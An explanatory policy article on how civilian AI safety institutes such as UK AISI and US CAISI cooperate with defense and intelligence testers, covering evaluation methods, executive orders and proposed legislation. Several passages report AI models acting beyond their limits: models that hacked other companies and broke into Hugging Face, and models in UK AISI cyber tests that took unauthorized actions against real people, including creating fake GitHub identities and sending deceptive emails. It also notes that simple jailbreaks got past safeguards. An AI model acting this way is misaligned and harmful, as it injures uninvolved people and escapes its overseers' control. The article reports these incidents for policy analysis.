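# Cooperation between civilian AI safety institutes and defense test organizations

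## The two kinds of government tester

Civilian AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable commercial AI models for dangers to national security. Defense test organizations examine the systems that armed forces plan to use, and a growing number of those systems contain the same commercial models. The institutes belong to departments of commerce or technology, but most people who know how to make a nerve agent or how a hostile state breaks into a network work for the military, the intelligence services or the nuclear weapons laboratories. Institutes usually need their help to make tests realistic. Officials and analysts disagree about how close this cooperation should be and who should lead it, and they often have little public evidence to draw on because much of the work is secret.

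The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An engineer who designs a missile knows roughly what it will do before the first launch, but the developer of a frontier model trains it on an enormous body of text and code and finds out afterwards what it can do. The same model that drafts a business letter may also find a flaw in a bank's software. Nobody can tell from its design which dangerous tasks it can do, so somebody has to test for them.

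### How a national-security evaluation works

A national-security evaluation is a test of how far a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a weapon or do other grave harm. Evaluators begin by choosing a threat: who the attacker is, what that person wants, and at which point the attempt would normally fail. The choice shapes everything after it, because a model that teaches a novice a great deal may teach a state weapons laboratory nothing. When UK evaluators tested publicly available models in April 2024, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), they covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of the models' safeguards, and autonomous systems. (Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help.)

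The next step is to write the tasks. A recent American example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with the US government's civilian institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject, experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier chemistry tests consisted of openly harmful requests, but Scale's researchers wanted realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesize a protein.

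Scale also kept the questions private. Once a test spreads, its questions tend to end up in the data developers use to train the next model, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Publishing even an unclassified test in full therefore reduces its value, but when questions are withheld, outsiders have to take some of the result on trust.

Evaluators also need access to the model, ideally before its public release. In the United States they get it through voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because evaluators want to know what a model is able to do and can't learn this when it refuses. Safeguards also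 fail, and in its 2024 exercise UK AISI found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, got past them.

Once evaluators have the model, they try to get its best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. They reword instructions, supply worked examples, allow repeated attempts and connect the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Scaffolding is the software that links a model to its tools and lets it work through a long task. A model with good scaffolding can do things that it cannot do in a chat window. In May 2024 UK AISI said its in-house agents (models that act through tools over many steps) were among the top three on GAIA, a public test of general assistants. Governments put effort into elicitation because evaluators who do it badly are likely to report that a model is safer than it is, and a more patient criminal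 may later discover the capabilities they missed.

Scoring is easy when each task has one checkable answer. Early in 2026, the US institute released draft guidance on automated testing of this kind, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, automated tests work best on structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less well on tasks where judgment or human involvement matters. Experts have to grade the latter by hand.

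Agents make scoring even harder. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test them, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made during the process.

A test score alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. When Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem, accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. Whether 67% is alarming depends on how well a person would do without the model. Evaluators call the difference the model makes "uplift", and the most direct way to measure it is a human uplift study. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testers, defines such studies as measuring whether AI meaningfully improves a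 user's ability to do a task compared with a status quo.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using a search engine, while 25 of another 100 complete it with the model's help. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A second model might score higher on written questions but help only 12 novices in 100 succeed, which would make it less worrying. Studies like this need many volunteers and a lot of time, so evaluators often settle for simpler comparisons with experts' scores on the same tasks or with an earlier model whose risks they already understand.

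The results that FedScoop reported for DualChem compare models with each other and with experts' ratings of how severe each question is. They also show that models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. That is useful to know about safeguards, but it does not establish how much further a novice would get in a laboratory. NIST, in a list of open problems in AI evaluation, describes the general trouble as one of construct validity, which means whether a test measures the thing that people claim it measures. Answering chemistry questions and making a chemical weapon are different accomplishments. Public guidance on the comparison step is also very new: the US institute opened its first draft for comment on November 24, 2026, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the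 US government's official term for AI.)

### How armed forces test

Military testing is much older and developed around buying equipment. The United States divides it into developmental and operational testing. A developmental test checks whether a system meets its specification. The program office buying the system runs these tests with the contractor, usually on ranges or in laboratories where engineers control the conditions. An operational test checks whether the system works for its intended military users in realistic conditions. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an operational test organization outside the program offices, so that the people who want the purchase to go ahead do not evaluate the system.

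Developmental testers of a drone whose software identifies armored vehicles might fly it over a range on a clear day and count how many vehicles it identifies at the distance in the contract. Operational testers would give it to an ordinary crew at night, with the radio jammed and decoys on the ground, and see whether the crew finds its targets faster than it did before. A system can pass one test and fail the other, for example if the software meets its accuracy figure but raises so many false alarms that the crew switches it off.

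The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the Pentagon office that oversees the military services' operational tests. Congress created the post in 1983, after members began to doubt the tests the services relied on when buying weapons. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office cannot cancel a program, but federal law bars a major weapons program from moving past small early production runs until its initial operational testing is complete.

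Both kinds of military test start from a task the buyer wants done, while a national-security evaluation starts from a task the government wants to prevent, and the assumed user is an enemy or a criminal. Evaluators therefore look for the worst result a determined person could get from a model, whereas a commander cares about how well it usually performs and how often it fails. NIST lists distinguishing best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability among its open questions, so the science needed to connect the two kinds of result is unfinished.

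### The civilian institutes

Britain's institute came first, growing out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023. It took the name AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Ian Hogarth, its first chair, wrote in the UK AISI progress report that the department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

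From early on, the external advisory board of the UK's AI Safety Institute included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. On February 14, 2025, the institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

The Biden administration announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center to develop guidelines and best practices for AI security, according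 to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. He also made it the government's main contact for companies that want their commercial models tested.

In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though nearly everything it has published uses the older initials, CAISI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

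Neither institute can block the release of a model. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to its findings. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, although Transformer judged that it had more influence across its own government.

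The US government can obstruct a release by other means, and did so in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, appears to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline. Transformer reported that CAISI was nonetheless peripheral to the decision, which came out of a contest among advisers and business leaders with access to the president. That account rests partly on unnamed sources, but it fits CAISI's legal position, which lets it inform a decision but gives it no formal part in making one.

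The institutes do have early access to models, so developers can fix the weaknesses they learn of before release. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its agreements. It is hard to tell from outside how often developers make such fixes in the United States. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and the Associated Press reported that by August Congress was asking why. For most of CAISI's evaluations, the public therefore knows little beyond the fact that they took place.

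### The defense side

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, has no single AI tester. The most relevant office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The department formed it in late 2021 by merging several units, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and the Maven program, and it became fully operational in 2022, according to MeriTalk. It has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering since August 2025.

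In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, without changing its existing programs. According to ExecutiveGov, the office supports programs including the Maven Smart System, the department's data platform, and GenAI.mil, a generative AI hub with 1.7 million users. It has also written test guidance for the military services, but its main job is getting AI into use. The operational test office, by contrast, does not buy anything.

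The National Security Agency (NSA) is harder to classify. It belongs to the Department of Defense, and its director is a serving military officer, but it is a spy agency and does not test weapons for purchase. It intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. It can offer civilian evaluators knowledge of how skilled attackers operate, which helps them judge whether a model's hacking ability is ordinary or dangerous.

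The National Nuclear Security Administration is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It is part of the Energy Department, a civilian department, but it maintains the US nuclear stockpile and oversees the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Only people with access to secret weapons data can write or grade a serious test of whether a model helps someone build a nuclear bomb, and many of them work in those laboratories. For AI testing, the agency belongs with the defense bodies because it holds this data, even though it is not under military command.

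The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the science body of Britain's Ministry of Defence, does research and advises the armed forces. Its site at Porton Down has long been the center of British work on defense against chemical and biological weapons. GCHQ is also hard to classify because it works closely with the military but answers to the Foreign Secretary. UK AISI works with GCHQ's public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, among other agencies.

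### "Super intelligence" in US official usage

Several of these new names come from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Trump had argued a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute, and it leaves statutes, earlier regulations and existing contracts unchanged. It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days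 to propose a new legal definition. NIST's web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30. In US documents from late 2026, "super intelligence" therefore covers a simple image classifier as much as a frontier model, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that surpasses people.

### Four views of the relationship

Some people want a civilian institute to deal with the developers and bring in defense experts as each test requires. CAISI does roughly this through TRAINS, a taskforce of US agencies that it convenes. Others want the security agencies to lead because they hold the relevant secrets. The closest arrangement to this is Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive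 order* (2026). A third proposal keeps the institute in a civilian department but makes national security its central task. UK AISI, which has a partnership with Dstl, comes closest to this model. A fourth view is that civilian institutes and defense testers should stay apart, because a body that judges models on the public's behalf should not depend on the agencies that buy and use them.

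## The case for a civilian institute as convener of defense experts

Supporters want one civilian body to deal with the AI companies and to call in military, intelligence and nuclear experts when a test needs them. Their main reason is trust. An unreleased model is highly valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and the version a developer hands over for testing may answer dangerous questions. NIST has written measurement methods with industry for decades. It buys no weapons, collects no intelligence and has no power to punish a company for a bad result. Supporters expect managers to agree to its requests more readily than to a spy agency's, and to find those requests easier to explain to employees and foreign customers.

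Supporters also want to spare developers repeated requests. Different agencies have expertise in hacking, nuclear weapons and nerve agents, and each might reasonably want to examine a new model. If they approached the developer separately, it would have to negotiate access, security terms and a timetable with each one in the weeks before a launch, and it might turn some down. If a single institute coordinated the requests, the developer would negotiate only once. The institute would find experts who can recognize a dangerous answer and would pass their findings back to the developer.

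At least one large developer supports the idea. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law, OpenAI asked for a strengthened CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI had other interests at stake, since the blueprint would also write several state AI laws into federal law and then bar states from going further.

It is hard to check whether companies prefer a standards body, because no military body has offered them the same terms. Several of the companies that let CAISI test their models also sell models to the Pentagon, so they don't object to the military as a customer. Lending the military an unfinished model with the safeguards off is a bigger step. Supporters' guess that companies would hesitate to do so is reasonable and may well be right, but for now it is still a guess.

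### The 2024 memorandum

The US government once had a written plan along these lines. In October 2024 President Biden issued *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an order to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress and that a later president could withdraw. It made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety testing. The institute was to lead the unclassified tests, and agencies with secret knowledge were to add classified ones.

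If a developer had offered an unreleased model under this plan, the institute's staff would have tested how much it could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and how well it could act on its own. NSA's AI Security Center would have run a classified test of how much the model could speed up an attack on computer networks. The Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, would have handled nuclear and radiological questions. The department would have had 30 days from receiving the model to complete a first evaluation, testing the model largely as delivered and, where appropriate, a version with extra training to bring out more of its ability.

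Every agency then had 30 days to share its results with the institute, as far as classification rules allowed. If the government concluded that a model could do serious harm, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do about it. A company would therefore have dealt mainly with one office, even when most of the knowledge behind a finding came from elsewhere.

Responsibility for chemical and biological weapons tests was harder to assign. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to plan classified tests. They were required only to consult the Pentagon, although its laboratories do much of the country's work on chemical and biological defense. Biden also told the planners to make sure that nobody could mistake the tests for weapons development. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous may involve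 work that looks to outsiders like an attempt to do so, and the United States has promised by treaty not to develop biological weapons.

The memorandum brought civilian and defense experts together to test models for misuse, but it did not let the institute judge whether a model was fit for the government's own national-security use. That job stayed with the agency that wanted to use the model, which could also run its own tests before buying.

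Little of this had time to become routine. The first deadline for building a testing capability was February 21, 2025, 120 days after Biden signed the memorandum and a month after President Trump took office. Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but he left the memorandum in place for more than a year.

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a replacement for Biden's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the old memorandum and the guidance that went with it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and making the armed forces depend on single vendors. Those complaints are about how the government buys and uses AI, not about who should test commercial models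 for danger.

Trump's replacement memorandum is also mainly about buying and using AI, but it weakens the institute's position. Its list of fifteen addressees omits the Secretary of Commerce, whom Biden's memorandum included. It drops the rule that agencies must share test results with the institute within 30 days, and nothing in the public text replaces that rule, though the classified annex Trump also ordered could address the subject. The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence are now responsible for standard methods for testing AI in national security.

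The new memorandum also weakens the case for a single point of contact. It directs several security agencies, working through NSA's AI Security Center, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include joint exercises that attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable". A developer may now hear from CAISI and NSA separately, and no published rule determines which goes first.

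### The TRAINS taskforce

The institute began bringing the agencies together before any of the memorandum's deadlines. On November 20, 2024, it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, or TRAINS, which it would chair. Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that the institute would use the taskforce to centralize existing expertise in AI and national security from across the government.

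The taskforce's first members from the Pentagon included CDAO and NSA. The Department of Homeland Security joined with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, water systems and other essential services. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, also joined. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten of the department's national laboratories as members. They are the three nuclear weapons laboratories and seven others (Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River), whose work ranges from reactor research to basic physics.

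Members agreed to share their knowledge, equipment and other resources with the taskforce. Together they would develop new tests, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. The subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

NIST also listed "conventional military capabilities" without explaining the term. Since the memorandum left the military's own purchases to the military, the term most likely refers to help a model could give with ordinary weapons, such as guiding a hostile group through building an armed drone or a small missile. Few people at a standards agency could grade a model's answers about weapons, so the institute would depend heavily on its defense members here.

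The TRAINS taskforce lasted longer than some people expected. When it began, Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the institute's future. NIST says the taskforce has since expanded and, as of May 2026, included participants from more than ten agencies. NIST's original announcement named six departments and agencies, counting Commerce and treating NSA as separate from the Pentagon. NIST did not name the new participants' agencies.

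This is good evidence that officials in many agencies found the taskforce worth joining under two very different administrations. It is weaker evidence about the present, because NIST updated the figure on May 4, 2026, a month before Trump withdrew the memorandum that TRAINS was set up to carry out. Agencies can keep meeting without a presidential order, but the chair has no publicly known power to make a member attend, share a secret or lend an expert.

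### What the AI Action Plan asked for

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks. CAISI would do this in partnership with the models' developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also recommended that CAISI and the national security agencies examine AI systems from adversary countries for security weaknesses, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or get into a system. Finally, it recommended that CAISI work with the security agencies and research institutions to keep national-security tests up to date.

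This division of labor is close to the one in Biden's memorandum, with the same civilian body leading and the same kinds of experts supporting it. The largest addition was attention to foreign models. But these were recommendations, and the plan did not require other agencies to send CAISI their results.

### How the agreements with developers work

CAISI can bring defense experts only to models it has access to, and it gets that access through agreements with developers. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. It had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce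 Secretary's instructions and the Action Plan.

NIST's announcement of the May agreements outlines the process. A developer lets CAISI test a model before public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI may examine the model again afterward. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the interagency experts in TRAINS give regular feedback. The developer can improve its product if it chooses, and officials learn what the newest models can do and how American models compare with foreign ones.

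The May agreements also support testing in classified settings, where experts can ask questions that would themselves reveal a secret, such as whether a model has correctly worked out a detail of weapons design. This requires trust on both sides, since the government has to keep the secret material from the company, and the company has to let the government run its model where its own engineers may not be able to watch.

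The announcement omits several details that matter to the argument. It does not give a minimum period of access, so testers might get two months with a model or two days. It does not specify whether a developer must offer every major model or may choose which ones to submit. It also does not mention what CAISI tells the company when part of a finding is secret. An expert might conclude that a model had revealed something dangerous about a weapon but be unable to tell uncleared engineers which answer was the problem.

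CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it may have tested some models more than once, after their developers changed them. The announcement does not list the unreleased models tested. It also does not give the number of evaluations that took place in a classified setting or included people from a defense agency.

CAISI has published reports on only a few of its evaluations. One of them, mentioned in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, compares models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's main models, so CAISI could test them without the company's help. The report therefore shows what CAISI's staff can do with a model, but very little about how the agreements work in practice.

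### Where a voluntary system is weak

Because the agreements are voluntary, a company without one can release a model that CAISI has never tested. Supporters accept this for the sake of cooperation. They argue that companies forced by law to submit their models might hand over only the minimum and let their lawyers answer the questions. Testers learn most when a developer's engineers want to find the flaws and explain how the model works.

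Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks voluntary testing relies too much on companies' good will. He said in November 2026 that it cannot substitute for national-security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would require developers of powerful models to let the NSA examine them before release.

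The most persuasive point on his side is that a developer has the most reason to skip a test when it is behind its competitors or suspects a bad result, which is when the public most needs the test. No public record shows how often companies have held models back from CAISI, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is. Five leading developers signed, which suggests that the burden has been tolerable so far.

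Companies can also lose trust in a civilian tester for reasons the tester doesn't control. CAISI seems to have had little to do with the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models, but a company's lawyers would still notice that the department asking for voluntary access can also take a product off the market. The case for a civilian institute rests partly on its having no power over companies, and although CAISI itself has none, the department above it does.

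### Attempts to put CAISI into law

A basis in statute would answer part of this worry and protect CAISI from being renamed or reassigned at short notice. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June 2026 that Congress had never formally authorized the center. Its role as the companies' main contact comes from the Commerce Secretary's instructions, which he or a successor can change.

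Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has been the most active advocate of a permanent center. At a hearing in January 2026, he said it would be unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" and called CAISI's evaluations essential for regulators who deal with AI in their own fields. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law but wanted it to concentrate on writing standards. These are somewhat different institutions, because a center that mainly writes standards needs people from industry but has much less need for weapons scientists with security clearances.

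In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026. The bill would also put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* adds that it would create AI testing facilities that draw on the Energy Department's national laboratories. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but went no further.

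The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced with bipartisan support on June 18, 2026, deals more directly with CAISI's work than any other bill. It would have Commerce set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center's director would make voluntary agreements with developers for classified and unclassified tests, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These powers would give the center a formal way to contribute to decisions like the one on Anthropic's models.

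The bill would protect information that developers give the center. The center could not publish it without the developer's consent, people could not obtain it through freedom-of-information requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. These terms would probably make developers more willing to cooperate, but the public would have to rely on the director's judgment about which results to release and on the companies' consent for much of the detail.

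The bill does less to secure help from defense agencies. The director must consult the secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Unlike Biden's memorandum, however, the bill does not require those agencies to lend experts, write test questions or share what they have learned from their own tests. It also does not mention TRAINS. This is a serious gap because CAISI's usefulness depends on other agencies' knowledge. The bill could guarantee CAISI's existence and still leave it without the people it was meant to convene.

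The center would not be fully permanent either, since the section creating it would expire after five years. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the most that Congress allowed CAISI for fiscal 2026. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, as in a broader draft he had written with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

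A month later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which could change the relationship between Commerce and the companies much more. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write binding rules for the largest developers and license private organizations to check them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

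Congress could pass both bills, and their supporters overlap. Together, the bills would put a confidential, voluntary tester and a regulator with emergency powers in one department. Much would then depend on the ban on using developers' information for regulation. If a tester at the center found that a model was about to cause a disaster, colleagues elsewhere in Commerce would have the power to stop it, but it is unclear how much of the evidence the tester could show them.

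Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new Democratic majorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a separate, NIST-led process for testing models. A civilian tester has support in both parties, but so far they agree little on how much power it should have.

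### What defense members have contributed

Supporters of this arrangement need to show that defense experts make particular tests better than civilian staff could make them alone. There is very little published evidence of this. NIST says that evaluators from across the government "may participate" in tests and that TRAINS members regularly give feedback. These statements describe a channel for help, but they don't identify any test in which NSA supplied a hacking technique or Los Alamos graded the answers.

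The members' own accounts don't provide the missing information. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named its two representatives when it joined: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja said that the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before release and help determine whether the models could be used for harm. The article describes no test and appeared five weeks after the launch, too early to report results.

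The lack of published examples is poor evidence that defense members contribute nothing, because secrecy could explain it. If NSA had shown CAISI how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks, neither agency would announce it. A weapons laboratory might not even want to confirm which models it had examined, because an adversary could take a particular interest in those.

The strongest claim for this arrangement can't be checked from outside. CAISI could help without giving secrets away by stating, for each evaluation, which agencies took part and whether they wrote questions, ran the model or only commented on the results. It could also report how often a classified test had changed the conclusion of an unclassified one. If that happened regularly, it would easily justify the trouble of bringing so many agencies together, but if it almost never did, CAISI might do nearly as well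 by hiring a few more specialists of its own.

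## The case for security agencies in the lead

CAISI has to rely on other agencies for secret knowledge, and outsiders can't tell how much those agencies share. Some officials and legislators instead want the agencies that hold the secrets to write the tests and set the pass mark, at least for cyberattacks, which they consider the gravest near-term danger.

Cyberattack comes first because it has fewer practical obstacles. A person who learns from a model how to make a nerve agent still has to obtain the ingredients and survive the work, but a person who gets a working attack program needs only a computer and a target. Models are already good at cyberattack. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for fear that people would misuse its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official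 says* (2026). In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked other companies three times, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

To judge how dangerous a model's hacking skill is, testers have to compare it with what attackers can already do, and much of that is secret. If a model found a flaw in a common office router, a civilian tester who had never seen the flaw would be alarmed, but an NSA analyst might know that a foreign intelligence service has used it for two years and would gain nothing new from the model. Conversely, a technique that looks routine might defeat a device that protects a military network, and only the people who run the network would know. If a civilian institute set the pass mark, its staff would have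 to see this secret material or trust NSA's number. Supporters would rather leave the decision to people who can see the evidence behind it.

These agencies can also act on what they learn, because NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) help defend networks. If they find that a new model is good at breaking a certain kind of software, they can start fixing that software before attackers get access to the model.

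Supporters of putting security agencies in the lead can also point to accidents in civilian testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that UK AISI disclosed one such case in the summer of 2026. During its cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A model on an isolated classified network could not have reached those people. But UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and a civilian tester can isolate a model too, so the episode supports isolation more than military control.

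### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order that comes closest to this view. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to build a testing system for frontier models: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through the CISA director). The order gives no reason for including the Treasury, but banks are obvious targets for hackers.

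The three departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. It has the security agencies write the test and lets Commerce comment, whereas Biden's memorandum had put a civilian body in the lead, with contributions from the security agencies.

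Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause applies only to hacking. A model that could help someone culture a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered, so the order does not change chemical, biological or nuclear testing.

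The NSA director makes the final determination, which under the order's loose wording could mean setting the threshold, deciding on each model, or both. Analysts at IAPS, a think tank, take it to mean that the director determines which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon as appropriate. Commerce is missing from this second list, so NIST, which has a right to be heard while the agencies design the test, has no stated right to comment when NSA applies it to a particular model.

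The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Companies can refuse to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that NSA applies the label through a benchmark that a company can neither see nor contest. By its own terms, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that thinks NSA has made a mistake would need some other legal ground to sue.

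Under clause (b), the departments must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can provide access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this inaccurately as a month before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on June 1 and to the public in August. The government's 30 days would begin on May 2, and officials might know about the model for three months before the public could use it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days under the clause.

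The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of essential services can find and fix weaknesses before a model spreads. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, and it sets up a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, NSA, CISA and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Supporters of the order see these repairs as the main benefit of early access, since a month of testing without repairs would do little for security. But early use of the most capable model on the market is also a commercial advantage, and the order has no criteria for who gets it.

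Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license or any other official permission that a developer would need before releasing a model. The three departments therefore cannot make the voluntary framework compulsory under the order alone. The clause does not remove the government's powers under other laws, such as the power to impose export controls, which it used on Anthropic's models that same month. The administration made those models available again after working with the company on security.

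### The draft that came before

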